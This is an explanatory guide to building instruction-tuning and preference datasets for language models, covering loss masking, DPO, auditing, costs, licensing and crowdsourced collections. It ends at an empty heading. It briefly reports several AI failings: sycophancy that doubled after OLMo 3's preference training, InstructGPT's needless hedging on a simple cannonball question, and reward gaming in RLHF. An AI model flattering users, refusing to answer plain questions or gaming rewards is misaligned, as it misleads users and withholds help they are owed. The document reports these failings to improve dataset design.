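# How to construct instruction-tuning datasets that align language models with human preferences

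## How a language model learns from demonstrations

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of demonstrations that teach a pretrained language model to behave as an assistant. Each demonstration pairs a prompt or a longer conversation with an answer for the model to imitate. Further training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People who build these datasets mostly want a model whose answers other people will prefer. This aim is related to accuracy and to high scores from an automatic grader, but the three often conflict. For example, readers can like a wrong answer, and a grader can give top marks to an answer that readers find tiresome.

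### From continuing text to answering

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given a question, it writes what might follow that question on a page. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, a plant-breeding treaty and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base, also identified Bush, but answered in two sentences with his name and dates in office. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because Tülu 3 also went through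 later stages of training, but Lambert credits SFT with the basic ability to reply in a question-and-answer format.

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gives the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue.

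After supervised fine-tuning, the model still only predicts the next token, but with different probabilities. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a method for finding where the probabilities changed. The aligned model writes an answer, and researchers check how highly the base model ranks each token given the same preceding text. According to *Nudging* (2024), that work found large shifts at only a small set of positions. *Nudging* adds that the two models disagree more where the base model is uncertain.

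*The Imitation Game* (2026) made the comparison on mathematics and reasoning problems, and its result is more informative for dataset builders. SFT changed the model's word predictions at many more positions than a reinforcement-learning method did, and the affected words included stock phrasings from the training solutions. A model trained by imitation learns the style of the answers as well as their content, so it is likely to pick up any verbal habits they share.

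### One training example

A training example can be written as a single string of messages, each consisting of a start marker, a role name, the message text and an end marker. The "system" message comes first and gives standing directions for the conversation, such as "Answer in as few words as you can." The "user" message follows and contains the question, in this case one from Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" The "assistant" message comes last and contains the answer, "The sun." PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents this layout, which OpenAI designed for its chat models. A user message and its reply make up a turn, and a multi-turn conversation repeats the user and assistant messages.

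The markers are reserved tokens that a base model may not yet know how to use. In the Llama 3 base model, for example, they are untrained, according to PyTorch. SFT teaches the model to use them. When a user later types a question, the chat software wraps it in the same markers and adds the one that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there with an answer. Without that last marker, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead. Formats also differ between models, even those built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and using the wrong markers makes either one perform drastically worse.

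It therefore helps to store roles and text separately and add the markers last, to suit the model being trained. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) drew on 17 public datasets for *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, and first had to convert them all to one role-by-role format. They repaired malformed tags and unfinished final turns, and dropped records that had no assistant answer to learn from.

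### The loss and its masking

Training needs a number to reduce, the loss. For SFT it is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens given the prompt, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes essentially as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\bigr]$$

Here x is everything before the answer, the answer consists of n tokens numbered y-1 to y-n, and p is the probability under the model's current parameters θ. Each term measures how improbable the next token of the answer was for the model, given the prompt and the answer's own earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens come from the demonstration, even where the model would have written something else. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the answer "The sun." works out like this:

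| Token | Probability before SFT | Loss | Probability after SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| sun | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 1.07 | | 0.34 |

Most of the initial loss comes from the first word, because a page with this question on it could continue in many ways, such as with another quiz question, and a base model has to spread its probability over all of them. In a real training run, the end marker would usually count as a fourth token, and the model learns to stop from it.

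Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and it measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Here it falls from 2.9 to 1.4, roughly as if the model had gone from choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step to choosing among one and a half. Low perplexity means that a text is close to what the model would write, which is not evidence that the text is true.

Trainers commonly add up the loss on all answer tokens in a dataset and divide by the number of those tokens, as in the formula in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Every token then has equal weight, so a long answer has more influence than a short one. In the Rufus-Air mixture (the set of data sources in one training run, with the share of each), mathematics and coding-agent data made up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens that counted toward the loss. Anyone who sets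 proportions by counting examples may therefore be training on a rather different mixture from the one they intended.

The sum covers only the answer's tokens. Trainers mask the prompt by labeling its tokens so that the software skips them when it computes the loss. The model doesn't need to learn to write questions, system messages or the output of a search tool, because it receives these as input when in use. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes the usual rule for conversations, which is to count only the tokens between the marker that opens an assistant message and the next user marker. The model therefore learns to produce every assistant reply, with the user messages as context. In the Rufus-Air data, 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens counted toward the loss after masking.

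Full masking may not be the best choice, despite its popularity. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including the instruction's tokens in the loss and excluding only the template markers. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five starting models and three datasets, varying the weights on prompt and answer in steps between 0 and 1. Averaged over five benchmarks, full masking was not the best setting for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and full weight on both prompt and answer was best for only one. The best weights beat full masking by 6.55% on average.

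That figure is a generous estimate of the gain because it compares one fixed choice with the best of 35, picked on the same benchmarks that supply the score. In nine of the 15 combinations, the gain was under 5%. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a smaller test with a similar result, an average score of 39.4 when the prompt counted toward the loss and 38.7 when it did not, but it compares only one pair of settings. Masking the prompt remains a reasonable default. The case for trying something else is strongest when prompts are long and answers are very short, where Chatterjee and colleagues say earlier work found a benefit.

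The software's default is also worth checking, because it can depend on the data format. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* masks the prompt by default when the data are prompt-and-completion pairs. For chat messages, the builder has to turn on the option that limits the loss to assistant messages.

### What the loss leaves out

SFT shows the model one answer and makes that answer more likely. In the question about the moon and the sun, raising the probability of "The sun." lowers the total probability of all other replies, because probabilities add up to one. Those replies include a harmless rewording, "The sun is bigger", and an error, "The moon", and no term in the loss separates the two. Demonstrations also carry no grade, so SFT trains the model towards a barely adequate answer just as it does towards an excellent one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) makes the general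 point that maximizing the likelihood of text is largely separate from helpfulness, honesty or safety.

Preference tuning supplies the missing comparisons. It usually comes after SFT, and a typical record, as *WildTrace* (2026) sets out, is a triple: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answer that people would choose, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Han and colleagues give its loss, which for one triple is

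$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The preferred answer is y_w, and the rejected one is y_l. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, normally as it was after SFT. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling constant. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for any pair of answers. The loss falls only as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. If y_w is "The sun." and y_l is "The moon.", the training signal now contains the information that the second answer is worse.

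Comparisons don't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model family. The developers labelled an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected, assuming that the larger model writes better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer. Comparisons can convey more than demonstrations can, including behavior nobody meant to teach. After this training stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled.

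GPT-4.1 served there as an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or chooses between them in place of a person. Many published win rates also come from LLM judges. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred to another's. For example, Chatterjee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare their models' answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 60% would mean that GPT-4o-mini chose their model's answer for 483 prompts. LLM judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers.

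### From FLAN to Alpaca

The first large instruction datasets reworded existing material. In 2021, FLAN and T0 rephrased items from academic language-processing datasets, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative, as instructions with answers. Models trained on them got better at tasks they had not seen, but were less suited to what customers typed. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that labelers preferred the output of InstructGPT, which was first trained on human-written answers to real customer prompts, to that of models trained on the FLAN and T0 data. OpenAI attributed this to the academic tasks being unrepresentative, but InstructGPT had also been trained with RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

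Writing demonstrations by hand is expensive and slow, so researchers next had a model write most of them. Self-Instruct (2022) starts with a small set of human-written tasks and has a language model add new instructions and answers. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used this method to train Meta's LLaMA (the student) on answers written by text-davinci-003 (the teacher). Chatterjee and colleagues used a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset, which holds 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Lambert recalls the excitement over how much such small models could do, and a slogan of the period that instruction tuning is enough for alignment. He considers the later evidence against that claim obvious.

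### SFT in a 2026 training pipeline

SFT now comes near the middle of a long training sequence. It follows pretraining and often what Roitman calls mid-training, which typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text with extra mathematics, science and code. The later stages vary. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 go from SFT to DPO and then to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Rufus-Air has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last to limit the model's exposure to preference rewards, which are the easiest kind to game. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

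Opinions differ on how much SFT contributes to such a pipeline. In 2023, LIMA popularized the view that SFT teaches format and draws out what the base model already knows. Lambert thinks a version of this view is right for light training but increasingly wrong for heavy training. Roitman lists complex reasoning among the things SFT cannot reliably teach.

The Rufus-Air results are hard to reconcile with that. After SFT alone, on nine million examples, the model scored 90.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. GLM-4.5-Air, the official release, which received its vendor's full post-training from the same base, scored 84.2%. Rufus-Air did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scoring 68.2% against 73.9%. AIME has only thirty problems, so the lead amounts to about two of them, but a model that had learned only a format would probably have scored much lower. Much of the data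 consisted of long worked reasoning by other models, which may explain the result.

Later training stages also depend on SFT. *What Broke & Why* explains that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes. If a kind of answer is missing from both the base model's usual outputs and the demonstrations, later stages have nothing to reward. Preference training most visibly improves the quality of open-ended answers. The final RLHF stage raised Rufus-Air's creative writing win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the official release's 60.3%.

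## Choosing between new demonstrations and an existing collection

Alibaba's annotators wrote new conversations for Qwen, the company's first series of large language models. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, wanted natural dialogue in several styles, so they excluded data built from prompt templates, which they thought could limit the model's range. They also annotated examples dealing with violence, bias and pornography. Bellagente, Tow and colleagues (2024), in *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report*, instead pooled seven public conversational datasets for Stability AI's small open model. They dropped every conversation longer than eight turns and trained on the remaining 826,938 samples.

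Pooling existing datasets costs little, but the mix then depends on how much of each kind of data other people have collected. MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with worked answers, supplied 394,418 of the Stable LM 2 instruction-tuning samples, or 48%. ShareGPT, which holds conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, supplied 3,509, or 0.4%. The finished model scored 34.8% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, which was twice the base model's 17.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose less, from 38.9% to 41.8%. Two later training stages also contributed to those scores, but the larger gain in mathematics is about what one would expect from a dataset that is about half mathematics.

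Bai and colleagues credit their human conversations for Qwen's lead over other open models of similar size. But those models were also built on different base models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of better pretraining.

Most builders will probably get the bulk of their data one way and then fill a gap another way, as two teams did. To teach Qwen to use tools, Bai and colleagues showed the model a few examples and had it write more. They removed the bad ones with rules and human annotators, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle until they had about 2,000 examples. Bellagente and colleagues found that their model didn't know who had created it or what a language model's limitations are, so they had the base model write 10,000 opening messages and trained on generated replies.

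### Five ways to get demonstrations

Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, sorts methods of collecting training data into human-crafted, semi-automated and fully automated, plus selection from existing data. A builder who already has a collection needs a slightly finer division, because the prompt and the answer can come from different sources.

| Option | Prompt | Answer | Best suited to | Main risk |
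|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | Person | Person | Behavior that no available model shows reliably | High cost and uneven quality |
| New answers to human prompts | Person, often from chat logs | Model | Realistic questions with weak or outdated answers | The teacher's errors and verbal habits |
| Restyled answers | Existing | Existing, then rewritten | Correct content in the wrong tone or format | Rewriting that changes the facts |
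| Models write both sides | Model | Model | Large volumes and subjects missing from the logs | Prompts unlike those of real users |
| Selected and merged sets | Existing | Existing | Common tasks that others have covered well | Inherited gaps and licence conditions |

Human-written data can be poor. Jiang notes that alignment data often lacks variety and contains annotation errors. Keeping the human prompts and replacing only the answers avoids much of the cost of writing by hand. The measured gain is in the section on extending an existing collection.

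Models that write both the instructions and the responses tend to produce the same few kinds of instruction unless they have something to start from. Jiang describes two solutions. In Lion, the teacher model finds instructions that the student handles badly and writes more like them, using 70,000 training examples in all. Web Reconstruction starts from ordinary web pages. A model either writes an instruction to rework the page, or treats the page as a rough answer, works out what question it would answer, and polishes the answer. Models trained on the resulting data beat those trained on earlier datasets by up to 16.65% across four instruction-following benchmarks. That figure is the best case, and three of the four benchmarks use an LLM judge, so it is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

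### Writing down the wanted behavior

The choice among these options depends on what the model should do, and a builder should write that down before looking at any data. A recent example comes from Reflection AI, which released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion at a time, and its developers built it mainly for coding, reasoning and agent work. They trained one teacher model for those skills and another for conduct towards users, then combined the two. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three tiers of principles guided the second teacher:

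| Tier | Principles | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Safety; identity as an AI assistant | No system, developer or user message may override them |
| Commitments | Accuracy; instruction following | The model should always try to uphold them |
| Defaults | Helpfulness, including completeness, efficiency and consistency | They apply in the absence of other instructions |

Accuracy here covers true claims, faithfulness to any documents supplied, and confidence that matches the model's knowledge. Ranking the principles helps the people who write and grade demonstrations, because one conversation often involves several. For example, a thorough answer that fills gaps with guesses should fail, because accuracy ranks above completeness.

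The ranking doesn't settle every conflict. Accuracy and instruction following share a tier, so a writer still has to decide what the assistant should do when a user demands a one-word answer to a question that can't be answered accurately in one word. Agreeing on a model answer for each such case prevents arguments later. Turning each principle into a question that a reviewer can answer from a single conversation also helps. Reviewers will grade more consistently if they are asked "Does the reply contradict the attached document?" rather than "Is the reply accurate?"

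### Auditing what already exists

The next step is to read a random sample of the existing collection against those questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers find 340 of 400 conversations acceptable, which is 85%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 81.5% and 88.5%. The margin reflects only the luck of the draw. If the reviewers are too lenient, or disagree with one another, the estimate can be much further off.

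An average can also hide poor results on one topic. Suppose 40 of the 400 conversations concern health, and reviewers accept only 24 of those (60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points) but 88% of the rest. The health sample is too small to give a precise rate but large enough to show a problem, so it makes sense to draw more health conversations and review them.

Reviewers should record why they reject each conversation. In the invented example, the 60 failures might consist of 25 outdated answers, 15 wrong ones, 12 in an unsuitable tone and 8 that contain personal details. Each problem needs a different remedy, so the pass rate alone is not enough to choose one.

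A random sample is a poor way to find out which behaviors a collection lacks. If a behavior occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of missing it (0.999 multiplied by itself 400 times). Finding none in 400 therefore shows only that the behavior is uncommon, probably occurring in less than about 0.75% of conversations. For rare but important behavior, such as responding to someone who mentions self-harm, searching the whole collection by keyword or with a classifier and then reading the results works better.

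### Deciding gap by gap

Reflection AI chose differently between new and existing data for different parts of Beam's dataset. For general conversation, the team took real users' opening prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and generated new conversations from them. For questions about long documents, it combined open datasets with tasks bought from vendors. An open-weight model wrote several answers to each task, and the team kept the best one if it scored well enough. This improved scores on long-document benchmarks without lowering those on shorter texts. To teach the model its identity, the team used both handwritten and generated conversations, since no outside collection would contain an assistant introducing itself as Beam.

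Reflection AI also wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact. Another model's answers would be little use for this, because they would show the limits of that model's knowledge, not Beam's. The team instead took an earlier version of Beam and sampled 16 answers to each question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If the model mostly declined to answer a question and was otherwise always wrong, the team kept an example of it declining. If it was mostly right and otherwise declined, the team kept a correct answer. About two-thirds of the resulting set were refusals to guess, and the set, like the identity examples, was a very small part of the training mixture.

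A missing behavior usually calls for new demonstrations, which people should write if the available models also get that behavior wrong. When an answer is outdated, the question is often still good and only the answer needs replacing. The new answer also needs checking, because the teacher model's knowledge stops at some date. Reflection AI audited replies to time-sensitive prompts and removed those that gave a guess instead of a statement that the model lacked current information.

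The evidence on language is mixed. Stable LM 2's base model was trained on six European languages besides English, but Bellagente and colleagues fine-tuned it without multilingual data. Its average score still rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points in each of the six languages, on tests mostly machine-translated from English. English demonstrations didn't seem to damage the model's knowledge in Spanish or Dutch. But those tests don't measure whether its replies sound natural to a Spanish speaker, and a builder who cares about that should commission at least some demonstrations from native speakers. Beam's developers, who were training mainly for English use, removed non-English text from their generated conversations.

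Privacy is a reason to avoid using chat logs. People type in names, illnesses and work documents without expecting a stranger to train a model on them, and they can sometimes be identified even after their names are deleted. A builder who commissions new conversations can tell contributors how the text will be used and ask them to invent personal details. Generated prompts about fictional people avoid most of the problem, if they weren't generated from real logs.

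### A worked example of cost

Prices should be compared per accepted example, since rejected ones cost money too. The figures here are invented. A human-written conversation costs $20, including review, and 80% pass, so each accepted one costs $20 / 0.8 = $25. A model-written conversation costs $0.05 and automatic filters accept half, so each accepted one costs $0.10. A person then checks 5% of the accepted model-written conversations at $4 per check, which adds an average of $0.20 per accepted conversation, for a total of $0.30.

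| Set of 10,000 (invented figures) | Human cost | Generation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All written by people | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 1,000 by people, 9,000 generated | $25,000 | $2,700 | $27,700 |
| All generated | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The mixed set costs about a ninth as much as the fully human one, and 90% of its cost is still for human work. Compared with generating everything, the builder pays $24,700 extra for the 1,000 human conversations. That is easy to justify if they show something the teacher can't do, but not if they are more recipes and cover letters that the teacher would have written just as well.

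Generated data is also cheap because people read so little of it. In the fully generated set, checkers read 500 conversations. If 50 are flawed, the other 9,500 probably contain about 950 more. Having a person read every conversation and reject the flawed tenth would raise the cost to $4.10 / 0.9, or about $4.56 per good example. That is still less than a fifth of the human price, but it is fifteen times the original estimate. Spot checks remove very few of the flawed examples, so they are best for deciding whether a batch is good enough to use.

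An audit looks cheap compared with these sums. At the same $4 per check, reading 400 existing conversations costs $1,600, the price of 64 newly written ones. Checking existing conversations and keeping only the good ones would cost $4 / 0.85, or $4.71, per conversation kept. These figures exclude fixed costs such as writing guidelines and recruiting contributors, which add the most per conversation in small projects.

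### Dataset licences

The licence of a publicly available dataset sets out what others may do with it, and commonly requires them to credit the source, share modified versions on the same terms, or avoid commercial use. A builder who merges several sets must meet all of their conditions, so one set restricted to noncommercial use can rule out selling a product based on the whole mixture. Recording the source and licence of every example lets the builder remove one set later without rebuilding the rest.

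A publisher also can't license rights it doesn't hold. A collection of chat logs may contain users' own writing, text they pasted from elsewhere, and answers from a commercial model. A permissive label on the download page doesn't establish that the publisher holds the rights to all three. Bellagente and colleagues describe their pretraining data as compatible with commercial use, but they describe their seven fine-tuning sets as publicly available, which doesn't imply permission for commercial use.

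### Model providers' terms

The provider's contract also restricts how answers from a commercial model can be used. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, customers own the outputs they receive but may not use the service to train competing AI models unless Anthropic expressly approves. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses, customers also own the output but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, except under a "Permitted Exception". In a copy of its business terms from June 2026, OpenAI allows customers to build classifiers that they don't distribute and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

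A customer can own a text and still have promised not to use it in a certain way. It is harder to say what counts as competing, which neither clause defines. A general-purpose assistant for sale is the clearest case, while a model that sorts a company's own invoices probably doesn't count. Neither clause sets a minimum volume, so both apply to 10,000 examples as much as to ten million. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access for a breach. OpenAI's agreement normally excludes claims for lost profits, but not when a customer has broken its restrictions.

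A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, so the status of secondhand data is unclear. Someone who downloads a public set of Claude's answers may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The person who published the set probably did, and those terms also forbid customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. Copyright may not restrict the downloader either. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether training on a model's answers can be theft if those answers aren't subject to copyright. Providers can also change their terms. Anthropic can do so with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so it is worth keeping a dated copy of the terms in force when the answers were generated.

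In 2026, these clauses became the subject of an international dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objected to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had alleged that the company downloaded their books from pirate libraries.

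*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a larger accusation in June, against operators linked to Alibaba, the company behind Qwen. In the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, called distillation common practice across the industry and the accusation an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three US security agencies sided with Anthropic in September. Their joint report named six Chinese companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026).

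The practical response has so far come mostly from the providers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no US trade sanctions over distillation as of mid-October, but Anthropic had stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which made its models' reasoning harder to extract. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to adopt the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that had not yet passed. By the end of that month, the crackdown threatened Chinese developers' progress, as chip controls already did, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

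Avoiding rivals' models can slow a builder's progress. ByteDance reportedly accepted this when it barred its researchers from distilling those models in 2023 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The slowdown is probably smaller for a builder who needs thousands of examples and can use an open-weight teacher, as Reflection AI did for its long-document answers. The builder should still read the teacher's licence, since some licences limit what others may train on a model's outputs. Reflection AI also often used earlier versions of its own model, which requires no one else's permission.

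## Collecting new demonstrations from people

Demonstrations that people write from scratch aren't subject to a model provider's terms, and one early public dataset was created for that reason. In March 2023 Databricks, a data-software company, released Dolly, a model it had trained on the Alpaca data. Customers asked whether they could use it commercially, but they couldn't, because an OpenAI model had written Alpaca's answers and OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), Databricks then held a contest in which its 5,000 employees wrote a replacement.

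OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, or labelers, for InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) instead relied on volunteers, who wrote the messages and gave them 461,292 quality ratings.

| | InstructGPT | Dolly | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | About 40 screened contractors | Databricks employees | Over 13,500 volunteers |
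| Size | 12,725 training demonstrations | 15,015 prompt-and-answer pairs | 161,443 messages in over 10,000 complete conversation trees and many unfinished ones |
| Language | At least 96% English | English | 35 languages |
| Quality control | Screening, detailed instructions, a shared chat room | Colleagues could edit one another's examples | Three reviewers per message, plus moderators |

### Where the prompts came from

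OpenAI had few usable prompts at first because people rarely typed instructions into GPT-3, so labelers wrote some. They wrote any task that came to mind, instructions with several sample questions and answers, and prompts based on uses that customers had mentioned when they joined the waiting list. OpenAI later collected more prompts from people who used an early InstructGPT model on its test page. It told them that it might train on their text, removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each user. It also split the data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training data and the test data.

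Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, and customers wrote the other 1,430. The total overstates the variety, because OpenAI made several demonstrations from one instruction by attaching different selections of its sample questions. The answers were also short. Ouyang and colleagues report a median of 18 tokens, about a sentence, for answers to labelers' prompts and 39 for answers to customers' prompts. Anyone who wants a model to give full explanations would need much longer demonstrations.

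Customers mostly wanted the model to write something: 45.6% of their prompts asked for open-ended generation and 11.2% for brainstorming, while only 3.5% asked for classification. Hugging Face's *No Robots* (2023), a set of 10,000 examples by skilled annotators, matches OpenAI's percentages exactly, with 4,560 generation examples, 1,120 brainstorming and 350 classification. Those percentages reflect what people on a waiting list wanted before ChatGPT existed. Copying them in 2023 was a reasonable way to fill a gap, but a builder who has any users should count what those users ask for.

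Databricks used seven of the InstructGPT categories and added a free-form one. Halfway through, it let employees answer questions that colleagues had written. They had to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, and rephrase them before answering. This is an easy way to match questions with people who know the subject.

OpenAssistant asked volunteers for prompts that reflected real needs and varied in phrasing, politeness and background detail. It also told them to avoid typos and grammatical errors in their prompts. That rule isn't worth copying, because real users often mistype. Trainers usually mask the prompt when computing the loss, so the model can practice answering misspelled questions without being trained to misspell.

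### Choosing the writers

OpenAI screened candidates in four ways. It measured how often they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, scored the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Only one of the four tests involved writing, and two favored people who already agreed with the researchers. Dataset builders who mainly need demonstrations should give the writing test more weight and include some ordinary prompts in it.

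Databricks and OpenAssistant accepted anyone willing to contribute and used incentives to encourage them. If all of Databricks' roughly 5,000 employees took part, each wrote about three examples on average. OpenAssistant awarded points and published leaderboards, but withheld much of the credit for a reply until other volunteers had rated it, so users gained little by rushing out bad replies. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked the users with the most complaints against them.

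Even so, a small number of enthusiasts wrote a large part of the OpenAssistant data. The OpenAssistant paper lists this as a source of bias, since those users' interests and values are probably overrepresented. A limit on messages per writer, like OpenAI's limit on prompts per customer, would reduce the problem but make the dataset smaller.

### Writing the guidelines

OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation priorities reflect what they really cared about, and that they left the hard question of when a model should refuse for later work.

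The evaluation instructions are still a good example of a rule for conflicting aims. Labelers were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer unless the other one was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as a loan, therapy or the law. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

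Guidelines can also lead a model to learn unintended habits. OpenAI told labelers to reward humility about what one can know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and then listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly responsible, though they didn't test this. A simple precaution is to accompany any rule that asks for caution with an example of a simple question answered directly.

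OpenAssistant's guidelines carry the same risk, because they told rankers to penalize replies without adequate warnings. More usefully, they told rankers to place a reply that admits to not knowing below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. Without such a rule, rankers can easily prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know". Volunteers writing as the assistant also had to be friendly and concise, check facts against credible sources, and present at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for an opinion.

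Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more employees would finish the task, and warned that consistency may have suffered. That was probably the right choice for people who write three examples each, but someone who will write three hundred can be expected to study a longer document.

### Growing and reviewing a conversation tree

OpenAssistant split the work into small tasks so that no volunteer had to write a whole conversation. Each conversation tree started with one prompt. Three people reviewed it, and a lottery chose which of the accepted prompts to continue. Volunteers then wrote alternative replies as the assistant, and three people checked each reply. Another volunteer followed up on a reply as the user, and the process repeated until the tree reached its target size. Several people then ranked the competing assistant replies.

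Under the settings in use when the paper was published, a typical tree could have one prompt, two replies, one follow-up to each reply, and two replies to each follow-up, for a total of nine messages. Each path from the prompt to a final reply is a complete conversation, so the tree holds four conversations of two turns each. Written separately, they would take sixteen messages.

Writing an opening prompt was an especially popular task, and the lottery chose only some of the prompts, so 52,159 of the 66,497 trees consist of a single message. Almost a third of the 161,443 messages are therefore unanswered prompts. The 10,968 complete trees contain 92,365 messages, and Kilcher and colleagues recommend using these trees for most purposes.

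Review and moderation removed 3,422 of 74,781 sampled messages (4.6%). An automatic toxicity detector rated the removed messages more toxic on average than those kept, but gave both groups low ratings. A dataset builder who relied only on such a detector would have kept many of the messages that people removed, perhaps for factual or grammatical errors.

### Settling disagreements

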